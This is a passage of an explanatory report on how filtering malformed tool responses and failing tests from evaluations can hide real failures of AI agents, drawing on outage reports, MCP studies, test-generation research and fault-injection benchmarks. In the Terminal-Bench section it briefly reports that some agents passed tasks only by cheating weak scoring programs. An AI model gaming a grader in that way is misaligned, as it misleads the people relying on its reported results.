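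The list of tools appears to explain the gain. When the researchers removed it but kept the rest of the warning, the agents did no better than with no warning. Restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. For the shop, this suggests that an error message should tell the agent what it can do next, such as trying a backup order system.

The learned rules still miss many faults. The researchers also tested the monitor on faults taken from a published account of failures in a working agent system. Whoever wrote these test faults hadn't seen the monitor's rules, and it detected about 46% of them. It caught 83% of faults in structured values, such as numbers, but 22% of those in which corrupted text still looked plausible. The monitor would also miss the altered orders described earlier, in which one legal status replaces another, unless another rule caught them.

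Warnings can also do harm. In 114 pairs of runs without injected faults, the monitor issued 16 false warnings. The monitor did not change the number of tasks completed, because five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it.

### When the test filter and the run-time check match

A run-time check changes what happens to the share q of inputs that the test filter would delete. The agent now receives an error message in place of each one. If r_e is the agent's failure rate after such a message, the deployed failure rate becomes

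R = (1 − q) · r_v + q · r_e.

In the earlier example with q at 20%, the overall failure rate was 12%. If clear error messages cut the failure rate on invalid inputs from 40% to 10%, the overall rate falls to 6%. Testing only valid inputs would still give a rate of 5% and miss a third of the failures. The argument for testing only valid inputs therefore holds fully only if r_e is close to zero, and evidence from Woo and colleagues indicates that it can be high.

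It also requires the deployed check and the test filter to agree. If the deployed check is looser, malformed records will reach an agent that nobody has tested on them. If it is stricter, the agent will get error messages where the test supplied data. Different versions of the same software can cause such a mismatch. The Model Context Protocol now lets tools return a list or a single number as structured data, and its developers warn that older clients may reject anything except a JSON object. Running the same version of the code in both places is safest, although a fault in that code will then affect both.

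Of the five grounds for deletion described at the start, only bad syntax and schema violations have a close counterpart at run time. A shop still has to receive a customer's message when no tool can grant the request. A realism check would block the rare genuine order for 9,000 kettles. Run-time checking is therefore no argument for filters that delete unsolvable or implausible tasks.

The shop would test the error path by running its 150 discards through the deployed check, collecting the distinct error messages, and inserting each one at several points in otherwise normal tasks, including just after a refund request. The check can also count the inputs it rejects in use, which would give the shop its first real estimate of q.

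## Whether malformed data reaches deployed systems

Until the shop has such a count, it can only estimate q from other people's systems. Malformed data reaches some of them, since it caused three large outages in 2024 and 2025. Finding out how often it reaches agents is harder, because most published figures count something other than tool responses.

### Three outages

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it data files with new detection rules. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one type of rule listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. A new rule required a particular value in the 21st field, so Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

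A validator had accepted the file because it relied on the definition and expected 21 values. The company's tests also missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and a wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type in March and April, according to its preliminary review, which Publicnow (2024) republished. Those rules worked as expected, but none of them used the 21st field, so they did not expose the mismatch either.

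Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, began with blank fields in a policy. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. A Google program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorized and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The new code never ran during the release because only a new kind of policy could trigger it. When such a policy arrived with blank fields, copies spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control tried to read a missing value and crashed repeatedly. Google describes no check on the policy before it spread. It faults the new code for lacking error handling and a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually. Google believes a flag would have let it catch the problem before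 the code reached customers.

The third outage came from a file that was too long. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to distinguish bots from people. Every few minutes, a database query produces a list of features for the model to use. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on November 18, 2025, a change in database permissions gave the query access to a second set of tables, which filled the list with duplicates. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software that read it allowed 200. The software detected that the list was over the limit, but its programmers hadn't provided a way to handle that error, so it crashed. Cloudflare doesn't discuss its tests, but it says the query relied on an old assumption about which tables the database would return. Anyone who shared that assumption would have had little reason to test an oversized list.

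Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash on the malformed file as the newer version did. It failed silently, giving all their traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away real visitors.

### Missing checks and faulty checks

Google and Cloudflare distributed data that nobody had validated. Cloudflare's own database had produced its data, and the company now plans to check such files as strictly as data from users. CrowdStrike validated its file, but against a definition that did not match the program.

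This difference determines whether a validity filter could have hidden the fault. If Google's testers had generated policies at random and deleted those with missing fields, they would have deleted the kind that caused the outage. A rule against duplicate entries would have removed Cloudflare's list. A filter based on CrowdStrike's definition, however, would have kept a rule with a specific value in the 21st field. Running that rule would have exposed the bug, but nobody had written that test.

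As one of its repairs, CrowdStrike changed its validator to accept only wildcards in the 21st field, which protects computers where Falcon still supplies 20 values. It also added tests that put a non-wildcard value in every field. If CrowdStrike later filtered those tests through the new validator, the filter would remove the one that reveals the crash.

None of the three companies reports having generated the input that caused its outage and then discarded it. The outages are evidence that malformed data reaches carefully run systems and can do enormous damage. They are poor evidence about q, since we know of these files only through the outages they caused. Each company had distributed many harmless files before the harmful one, so the share of bad files was probably tiny.

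### Tool errors on live servers

No company that runs agents appears to have published the share of its tool responses that are malformed. The nearest substitute is *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It gave each of 20 models 1,000 tasks on 36 live Model Context Protocol servers. Because the servers were live, they returned real rate limits, temporary errors and mismatched schema versions.

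When a model failed a task, another model read the record and chose the main cause from a list of 11. Of roughly 6,900 failures, 10.3% came mainly from failing to recover from an error and 6.9% from malformed arguments. Both percentages are shares of failed runs, not of calls, and the malformed arguments were data that agents sent rather than received.

The first figure, 10.3% of 6,900, is about 710 of the 20 models' 20,000 runs, so an error made the agent fail in about 3.6% of runs. The reference solutions average about ten calls per task. If the models made a similar number, at least one call in about 280 returned an error. The true rate must be higher, because this count omits errors that agents handled well.

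Even so, it isn't an estimate of q for the shop's schema check. Agents caused some of these errors by sending bad arguments. Many of the rest were probably well-formed messages, such as a notice that the agent had exceeded a rate limit. A schema check that allows error messages would keep those.

If a test filter had deleted every error response, as StableToolBench's keyword rule tried to do, it would have hidden about a tenth (10.3%) of the failures on this benchmark, going by the main causes that Bandi and colleagues report. The share ranged from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18.8% for GLM-4.7. Nearly two-thirds of all failures came from mistakes in understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early, which a test with no error responses could have revealed.

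There are two reasons to think the share is higher in ordinary use. First, each run is assigned only one main cause, so an agent that gave up after an error may be counted as having stopped too early. Second, the benchmark has its own filters. Bandi and colleagues chose servers with stable, well-documented software and fixed their versions, and experts confirmed that each task was possible by carrying out a reference solution. At the other extreme, more than half the recorded responses from the neglected services on RapidAPI looked like errors.

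### Faults that arrive as normal data

A count of rejected responses would miss many of the faults that live services produce. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 219 deliberately altered calls to commercial services from 27 vendors to learn when a service reports a bad request and when it responds as if the request were valid.

One service searches for people by job and company size. A search for the seniority level `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. When the researchers wrote `vice_president` instead, the service reported success but returned nothing. When they wrote the size range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, it again reported success but returned 160,884 people. It returned the same number with no size range, so it had evidently ignored the condition.

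The outcome depended on where the vendor had written the rule. If the rule was in the schema, for example as a list of permitted values, the altered call returned an explicit error in 111 of 111 cases. If the rule appeared only in the description for human readers, the call failed silently in 44 of 61 cases (72%). The researchers had altered these calls on purpose, so 72% is not a failure rate in normal use.

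Rules of the second kind are common. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that a program could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint only in prose. Agents break such rules even when no tester prompts them to. The researchers gave 12 models ordinary tasks, and when a description gave only examples of the accepted terms, the models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. The researchers had picked parameters likely to cause trouble, so this too is a test of difficult cases. They also work for Monid, which sells access to the services they tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

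Servers built for agents have a similar weakness. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of Model Context Protocol servers in which auditors deliberately induced 21 failures. The servers' structured fields flagged 18 of them but never gave a cause or a repair. Because the auditors induced the failures, the audit doesn't measure how often servers fail.

### Faults between the model and its tools

Malformed data can also arise inside the software that connects a model to its tools. In one case, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, returned malformed JSON, and the tool call disappeared without an error. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace this case to a bug report for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The fault types in their benchmark, *AgentRobustBench*, draw on such incidents.

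LangChain's changelog also describes a case where an agent could finish without a result or an error if the model's final answer didn't parse or broke the required schema. The application crashed later, when it tried to use the missing result. LangChain now raises an error as soon as the answer fails the check.

Developers sometimes deal with malformed data by making their systems accept it. Some models write a tool's arguments with single quotes, as in `{'a': 1}`, which is valid Python but not valid JSON. LangChain used to fail on these arguments, and a code change shown on SemanticDiff adds a second parser that can read them. A test filter with a strict JSON parser would now remove inputs that the deployed system handles correctly.

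In another incident, the data was valid but the receiving software rejected it. A new version of Ollama began attaching an identifier to each tool call, which the code editor Zed's schema didn't allow, so every tool call failed, as the developer tidely explains in *ollama: Fix tool calling*. Zed had to change its schema before agents could use Ollama again. Tests using messages recorded from the older version of Ollama would have shown no failures.

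Better models won't necessarily remove these faults. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that two of Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added made-up fields to their calls to the editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. Anthropic's older models didn't make this mistake. Pi rejected the malformed calls and asked the model to try again, although the edits themselves were usually correct.

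All five incidents involve a model's calls or answers, whereas the shop's filter checks what a tool returns. The incidents show another way malformed data enters a deployed agent, but they don't raise the shop's q.

### Why issue reports don't give a rate

An issue report shows that a fault happened at least once, but it doesn't record how many calls succeeded, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. The number of reports also bears little relation to the number of failures. Zed's schema broke every tool call for everyone using the new version of Ollama, yet it may have produced only a handful of reports. A fault that silently drops one call in a thousand may produce none, because users don't notice it.

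Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, made the largest collection of such reports. They started with 1,774 server projects on GitHub and excluded 1,301 for having few contributors, little history or no open issues. They then gathered up to 200 of the most recent entries from each remaining project and set aside discussions still open. That left 59,702 closed discussions, in which they eventually confirmed 833 faults.

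Of 59,702 closed discussions, 833 (1.4%) met the researchers' selection rules, which included a search for labels such as "bug". That percentage is not an error rate. The rules also removed many neglected servers at the start, and these probably fail more often than well-run ones.

Owotogbe and colleagues also surveyed 55 developers of these servers, who had experienced an average of 20 of the taxonomy's 27 fault types. This is good evidence that the faults are widespread among developers, but it doesn't show how often they occur, because a developer who met a fault once last year would give the same answer as one who meets it every hour.

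The mix of reports can also be misleading. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) attributes 16 issues to tools that developers had registered incorrectly, 7 to mismatched schemas or formats, and 3 to poor handling or reporting of errors. A tool missing from the agent's list is easier to notice than a badly reported error, so the counts may reflect how visible each kind of fault is more than how often it occurs.

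### From calls to tasks

For well-maintained services, the shop might reasonably start by assuming that between 0.1% and 5% of tool responses are malformed. This range is a judgement, since none of the studies above measured the quantity directly. As in the ten-call example at the start, the share of tasks affected can be much higher. If each response has a probability p of being malformed and the faults are independent, a task with n calls meets at least one malformed response with probability

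1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 1% and 50 calls, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| Malformed responses | Tasks of 10 calls affected | Tasks of 50 calls affected | Tasks of 200 calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Not every affected task fails. If the agent mishandles 40% of malformed responses, as in the invented example earlier, it would mishandle at least one in about 18% of 50-call tasks when 1% of responses are malformed.

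Real faults are often not independent. If 1% of responses are malformed on average, the share of 50-call tasks affected could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It would be 1% if every response in each affected task were malformed, and 50% if no task received more than one malformed response.

Outages push the figure towards the lower end. When Zed's schema stopped matching Ollama's messages, the failure rate for those users was 100% until they had a fix. Early in Cloudflare's outage, the system switched between working and failing because a new file, which could be good or bad, replaced the old one every five minutes. A short task could have met no faults or only faults, depending on when it started. Faults also cluster by tool. If one of the shop's ten tools always returns a broken record, tasks that don't need it are unaffected.

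Failures can also be linked across repeated calls. Li and colleagues repeated every call that a service had rejected, because a genuine rejection will happen again while a rate limit may have passed. An agent that repeats a call with a forbidden value will keep getting the same error. Retries can also cause new faults. When Google's crashed programs restarted together, they overloaded the database they all depended on, and the largest affected region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Thousands of agents retrying the same lookup at once could similarly overload a shop's order system.

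Because of this clustering, a week of logs may contain no outage and give a figure for q close to zero. The shop would do better to collect several months of data, record which tool and software version produced each rejected response, and count affected tasks as well as rejected responses.

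## Whether the discarded tests contained real faults

The shop's logs would show how often malformed data arrives, but someone would have to examine the discarded inputs to learn whether a test filter had deleted any that expose real faults. Researchers have examined the discards of language-model tools that write unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of a larger program. Many of these tools delete every test that fails, including any that fail because of a real bug.

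### Why a failing test is ambiguous

A unit test calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose a function should add two numbers but mistakenly adds an extra 1. A test that expects 1 + 2 to give 3 will fail, and a test that expects 4 will pass. A tool that keeps only passing tests would delete the first, which exposes the bug, and keep the second, which is wrong. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, present this function along with tests generated by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot based the expected answers on the faulty code, so one of its tests expected 4.

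A failure can also mean the function is right and the test is wrong. Models often get the expected answer wrong even when they choose a sensible input. *Nexus* (2025) asked a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write tests from program descriptions and traced the cause of each incorrect test. On six sets of programming problems, 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected answer, and the rest had an invalid input. Telling these bad tests from good ones that have found a bug is a case of the oracle problem described earlier.

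### Tools that keep only passing tests

Meta's TestGen-LLM, developed in 2023, treats a failing test as a fault in the test rather than in the code. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes its three filters, which delete any test that does not build, then any that fails at least once in five runs, and then any that does not run code the existing tests had missed. In a trial on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% built and passed all five runs, and 25% cleared all three filters. About a quarter of the tests that built therefore failed at least once.

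Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test "may reveal a fault", but they thought a wrong expected answer was more likely. They wanted a fully automatic process and had no oracle to tell the two apart. Discarding failing tests suits the tool's purpose, which is to catch later changes that break what the program already does. Meta's engineers accepted 73% of its recommendations during organized testing events.

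Other developers adopted the design. CodiumAI's open-source CoverAgent follows TestGen-LLM closely and also tells the model to avoid writing tests like those that failed. CoverUp, a research tool, shows the model each failure and asks for a corrected test. If a bug in the program caused the failure, the model may change the test's expected result from the right answer to the wrong one.

Researchers who compare such tools often make the same assumption. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, found that almost 43% of generated tests did not pass, and excluded failing tests when measuring effectiveness. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) classifies 623 failures as wrong expected answers on the assumption that the existing program is correct. According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of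 83 studies, the leading remedy for invented expectations is to run each test and discard those that don't compile or that reject behaviour known to be correct. That is safe if somebody has confirmed the behaviour independently of the program under test.

### What CoverAgent and CoverUp rejected

To find out what such filters delete, Mathews and Nagappan used 287 faulty programs that students had submitted for four assignments in an introductory Python course in Singapore. Each assignment had a correct reference solution. They gave the faulty programs to Copilot, CoverAgent and CoverUp, and modified CoverAgent and CoverUp to save rejected tests. Then they ran the tests on both the faulty program and the reference solution.

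A test that fails on the faulty program but passes on the reference has found a bug. One that fails on both is probably a bad test. One that passes on the faulty program but fails on the reference treats the bug as correct behaviour.

| Tool | Fails on faulty, passes on reference | Fails on both | Passes on both | Passes on faulty, fails on reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverAgent | 470 (rejected) | 1,296 (rejected) | 116 | 171 |
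| CoverUp | 400 (rejected) | 235 (rejected) | 29 | 62 |
| Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |

CoverAgent discarded 1,766 tests, of which 470 (about 27%) had found a bug. CoverUp discarded 635, of which 400 (63%) had found one. Of the tests the tools kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's treated buggy behavior as correct.

The rejected and kept figures appear to be in different units. CoverAgent's kept figures add up to 287, one for each program, so they must be counts of suites (sets of tests for one program). The paper's text describes the rejected items as tests, although a note under its table calls them suites, so adding the two groups together would be a mistake. A suite may contain several good tests and one that expects the bug, so the 60% and 68% are not shares of individual tests. CoverUp kept only 91 suites because it produced none for the other 196 programs.

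Copilot has no filter, and 194 of its 287 suites (68%) failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference. This suggests that models can often write a test that finds a student's bug, and that the filters cause much of the loss. The comparison isn't controlled, because Copilot differs from the other tools in other ways too.

### How far those shares apply elsewhere

Every program in the study had a bug. This makes the discarded tests look more valuable than they would be in ordinary work, because a failing test on a correct program is always a false alarm. If only one program in ten had a bug and the tools still wrote bad tests at the same rate, CoverAgent would reject about 47 tests that found a bug for every 1,296 that didn't. The share of rejected tests that found a bug would fall from 27% to 3.5% for CoverAgent and from 63% to about 15% for CoverUp.

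The programs were also short student exercises, and CoverAgent and CoverUp both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But Mathews and Nagappan tried a few bugs from real projects too. In one case, the Python library SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. When they gave the faulty code to CoverAgent and CoverUp, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and three large Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They took 145 past changes to these projects and inserted small errors into the code, such as a reversed comparison. They used only errors that the project's own tests had missed and that a model could write some test to detect. For each faulty version, the model wrote a test without seeing the correct code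 and had up to six attempts to make it pass. The researchers kept the tests that still failed, which an ordinary tool would have deleted, and ran them on the correct code.

Of 16,416 tests, 5,389 still failed on the faulty code. Only 626 of those (12%) passed on the correct version and so had found the error. This is lower than either share for student programs, perhaps because the errors were harder to find. The repeated attempts may also have turned some useful tests into passing ones. The share would be lower still in ordinary development, since all the code here was faulty. Charoosaei and colleagues add that many of the errors the tests found were obvious and unrealistic.

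The kept tests were a bigger problem. Of the 11,027 that passed on the faulty code, 2,482 (23%) failed on the correct code. In one case, the researchers had reversed a check for a missing setting in SciPy, so that an ordinary function call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. When the researchers followed such tests through later changes to the three projects, between 83% and 91% still accepted the error at the end. A programmer who fixes such an error will see a test fail and may think the repair has broken something.

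### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta has since built a system that looks for failures instead of deleting them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that should pass on the current version of a program and fail on a proposed change to it. Such a failure shows that the change has altered the program's behaviour. The new behaviour may be a bug or what the engineer intended.

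The researchers first looked for these tests among the discards of a system that writes passing tests. Of 13,001 tests that had failed on a proposed change, only 29 (0.2%) passed on the version before it. These discards came from ordinary development, where most changes contain no bug, which helps explain why the share is so much lower than in the other two studies. The comparison misses bugs already in the old version, since a test that finds one fails on both versions. Meta stopped searching these discards because the yield was so low.

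Deliberately looking for bugs worked better. In the more successful of two new methods, a model reads a proposed change and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, the system makes a broken version of the old program, writes a test that distinguishes the two, and runs that test on the real change. Of 811 tests written this way, 52 (6.4%) passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Across all the methods the researchers compared, 231 of 22,126 tests (1%) did so.

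Meta uses fixed rules and a group of language models to screen out likely false alarms among these failures, such as a test that fails because it imitates another component incorrectly. The screening reduced human review by about 70%. During a trial in September and October 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in use. The other 33 were false alarms, but engineers could dismiss each one in a few minutes because the team described the changed behaviour and asked whether they had intended it.

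Keeping failures meant generating thousands of tests, having staff review the candidates that survived screening, and accepting about four false alarms for every real bug. Meta's engineers evidently thought this worthwhile for changes that an earlier model had flagged as risky. The screening is another filter that could hide faults. Becker and colleagues believe it lost no real bugs, but they point out that almost all the candidates were false alarms, so the screening could score well on precision even if it labeled everything a false alarm.

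Agents can now do more of this sorting. In Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, a coding agent tested ten widely used programs, including PostgreSQL and PyTorch. The agent wrote tests that check a general rule, such as that a sorting function's output is in order, on many generated inputs. It investigated each failure, revised the test if it judged the failure a false alarm, and reported the rest. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's recent reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected 3, and had not yet answered the others.

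An earlier trial of the same agent, on Python packages, had a lower success rate. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) reports that the agent produced 984 reports at a cost of about $5.56 each, and that reviewers judged 56% of a sample to be valid bugs. This rate isn't directly comparable with the later one, because it comes from the researchers' own review, while the later rate comes from maintainers who chose which reports to answer.

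### Filters on outcomes and filters on inputs

CoverAgent's filter depends on the outcome of a run, because it deletes a test after the program fails it. The shop's schema check depends only on the input, since it deletes a tool response with a missing field before the agent uses it.

If the shop used CoverAgent's rule, it would delete the 43 responses that its agent mishandled and report a failure rate of zero. Such a filter is guaranteed to remove every failure, but it doesn't remove "exactly" the failures, since most of the tests CoverAgent rejected were simply bad tests. The schema check isn't guaranteed to remove every failure.

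The 27% and 63% are therefore poor guides to r_i, the agent's failure rate on the inputs the schema check deletes. They are shares of failed tests that had found a real bug, while r_i is a share of all deleted inputs. Also, a bad unit test usually has a valid input and a wrong expected answer, whereas a schema check deletes invalid inputs.

The property-testing agent combines the two kinds of filter differently. It reports failures that survive its investigation, but it is instructed to generate only inputs that the program expects, even if that means missing some valid ones. So it can find wrong results on valid data that CoverAgent would hide, but it will rarely find a program that mishandles malformed data.

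Solvability filters fall somewhere between the two, because they often depend on whether another system succeeded. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking the models that grade agents, researchers ran two models on a set of data-analysis tasks and dropped every task on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded. They acknowledge that this biases the dataset towards easier tasks. An early selection rule for *SWE-Serve* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, excluded 13 tasks that no agent had solved, without establishing that the tasks were invalid. If a new agent shares the weaknesses of the models used for filtering, such a rule will remove many of the tasks that the agent would fail.

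### Agents run on rejected tasks

A few researchers have run agents on tasks that a benchmark rejected. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, excluded tasks that three models had all answered correctly. When the researchers tested two other models on 102 of the excluded tasks, the models solved 92% and 95% of them, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks in the benchmark. Excluding these tasks therefore raised the measured failure rate. However, this filter removed tasks because they were easy, not because they were invalid.

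Terminal-Bench 3, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line, offers a closer match. Contributors proposed tasks, and reviewers turned many down after agents had already attempted them. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, sorted 555 rejected or abandoned submissions by the main reason and calculated average pass rates for several groups:

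| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Scoring program open to cheating | 41% |
| Broken or unpredictable setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instructions | 17% |
| Scoring program too narrow, or task too hard | 10% |

Agents usually failed the tasks rejected as broken or ambiguous, as critics of filtering would expect, but as with unit tests, a failure may be the fault of the test. The scoring program for an ambiguous task may mark a reasonable reading of the instructions as wrong. In a broken setup, the right response might be to report the problem, but the agent would get no credit for doing so.

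The same doubt applies to tasks the researchers examined more closely. Of the 639 tasks with scores, 125 had no honest pass from any agent. For 78 of these, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found a working reference solution and no sign of a defect. The reference solution failed on 14, and computing infrastructure caused most of the failures on another 8. Agents could pass 4 only by cheating, and the evidence for the remaining 21 was insufficient. On one task, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work, so the zero score gives no information about the agent.

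No published study appears to have taken the tool responses that a schema check deleted from an agent evaluation, run agents on them, and worked out which failures were real. Bloom's comparison, described earlier, uses a similar method, but its filter depends partly on the outcome. Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected whole tasks, often for several reasons at once, whereas a schema check deletes individual pieces of data.

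## How agents handle tool responses that are visibly broken

The nearest substitute for such a study is fault injection, in which researchers break some of the tool responses an agent receives and measure how much worse it does. Injected faults may differ from real ones, as a generator's mistakes do. But the researchers control when the faults occur, so they can estimate how often a visible fault makes an agent fail.

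### How an injector works

An injector is software that sits between an agent and its tools. It intercepts each call, decides whether to pass it on, and can change the reply. Chen and colleagues, who work at Amazon, set out the procedure for their benchmark, Bench2Robust. Suppose the shop's agent looks up order 4471. The injector then works through these steps:

1. If it has blocked the lookup tool for the whole task, it returns a message that the tool is unavailable and doesn't run the call.
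2. If the task has already had five random faults, or this tool has just had two in a row, it runs the call normally.
3. Otherwise it picks an outcome at random. The call has a 60% chance of being clean, a 26% chance of a visible fault and a 14% chance of a silent one.
4. For a visible fault, it returns an error message without running the call.
5. For a silent fault, it runs the call and alters the result before the agent receives it.

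Malformed responses make up 4 of the 26 percentage points for visible faults, and schema drift makes up 3.

Purely random faults can make indiscriminate retrying look skilful or a sensible retry look like a mistake, depending on whether the fault persists on the next call. Chen and colleagues address this with the blocking in step 1, which lets them decide in advance what each task requires. In some tasks the original tool still works, so a retry can succeed. In others they block one tool and leave an equivalent one available. They also train agents on tasks where they block every useful tool, but exclude these from the scored test because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping.

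Step 4 makes retrying safer than it is in real use, because a visible fault in Bench2Robust always means that the action never happened. In a real shop, a refund may already have gone through when the reply is lost. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate this case.

Other injectors are simpler. The one in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes one random draw per call. If a retry could fix the fault, it returns an error message. Otherwise, it runs the tool and modifies the response. *AgentRobustBench*, by Zhou and colleagues, always breaks the first call of each task and no others, then gives the model one more turn. This is less realistic than a long task with scattered faults, but it isolates the effect of a single error.

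### How far scores fall

Chen and colleagues ran seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly simulated customer service. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 pairings of model and task set when the injector was on. The table gives results for 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, and the average drop over all ten sets.

| Model | Retail tasks completed, no faults | Retail tasks completed, with faults | Average drop, ten task sets |
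|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 15.8% | 28 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.5% | 13 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 21.1% | 14 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 15 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% | 15 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% | 23 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% | 13 points |

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model at 4 billion parameters, had the largest drop, 46.7 points, on another set of retail tasks. The one pairing that improved involved only 50 tasks, and Chen and colleagues attribute that improvement and several of the smallest drops to chance. Bigger models didn't consistently lose less. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 each completed about 90% of a set of telecom tasks when there were no faults, and adding faults lowered their scores by about 20 points.

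A 40% fault rate is far higher than a shop would tolerate, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a severe stress test. They tried milder rates on Qwen3-4B, using 402 retail tasks:

| Calls with a random fault | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| 5% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 40% | 21.6% |

Even at a 5% fault rate, the agent's completion rate fell by 11 percentage points, a loss of about 17% of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. If a task takes ten calls, about 40% of tasks contain at least one fault at that rate. Among tasks it would otherwise have completed, the agent therefore seems to fail roughly four in ten of those with a fault. The same calculation at the 10% rate gives 37%. Both estimates are rough because the number of calls is a guess, about a third of the faults are silent, and some of the loss may come from tools that the injector blocked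 for the whole task.

### Malformed data compared with other visible faults

Many injectors leave out malformed data. Chen and colleagues compared nine other projects and found that four covered it. ToolBench-X, the project whose injector they consider closest to theirs, covers timeouts, server errors and schema drift but not malformed responses.

The breakdown by fault type covers only Qwen3-4B. The agent completed 11.5% of tasks affected by malformed responses and 14.9% of those affected by schema drift. For the other visible faults, the rate ranged from 6.2% for server errors to 15.2% for rate limits. For silent faults, it was between 21% and 34%. These figures can't isolate the effect of one fault, because a task could contain up to five random faults of different types. The rate for every visible fault is below the overall rate of 20.1%, probably because the tasks with the most faults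 count under several types.

AgentRobustBench avoids this overlap by injecting one error per run. Zhou and colleagues took 199 short tasks from five older benchmarks, altered them in 22 ways, and tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and reworded text lowered scores by less than 5 points on average. Extra tools with confusing names or descriptions usually lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, errors while a tool was running by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40.

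The figure of 40 is doubtful because of how the benchmark scores some of these tasks. In one, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can choose between `country_info.capital` and an added tool called `cou_info.cap`. The scorer accepts only the added tool, though nothing in the request favors it. Abbreviated names like this lowered o4-mini's score by about 60 points, while the other four kinds of misleading information lowered it by 10 to 16.

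Zhou and colleagues also report that the type of runtime error mattered little compared with the choice of model. Their detailed results show otherwise. Average drops range from 17 to 58 points across models and from 14 to 49 points across error types:

| Error message | Average drop, 21 models | Drop, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Response could not be parsed as JSON | 14 points | 4 points |
| Timeout | 15 points | 9 points |
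| Server error | 23 points | 10 points |
| Response broke the tool's schema | 30 points | 19 points |
| Rate limit exceeded | 43 points | 64 points |
| Credentials invalid or expired | 49 points | 61 points |

The message about unparseable JSON lowered the completion rate the least of the six. With no error message, the models completed 66% of the tasks, so a drop of 14 points means they lost about a fifth of the tasks they could otherwise do. They lost nearly half with the schema error, which the shop's agent would receive if a deployed check rejected an order with no status.

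ReliabilityBench offers less evidence on this point. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with only timeouts injected, 97.5% with only partial responses and 93.75% with only rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each percentage comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst conditions differ by four runs. The paper reports no separate result for malformed data or schema drift.

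### Errors that a retry cannot fix

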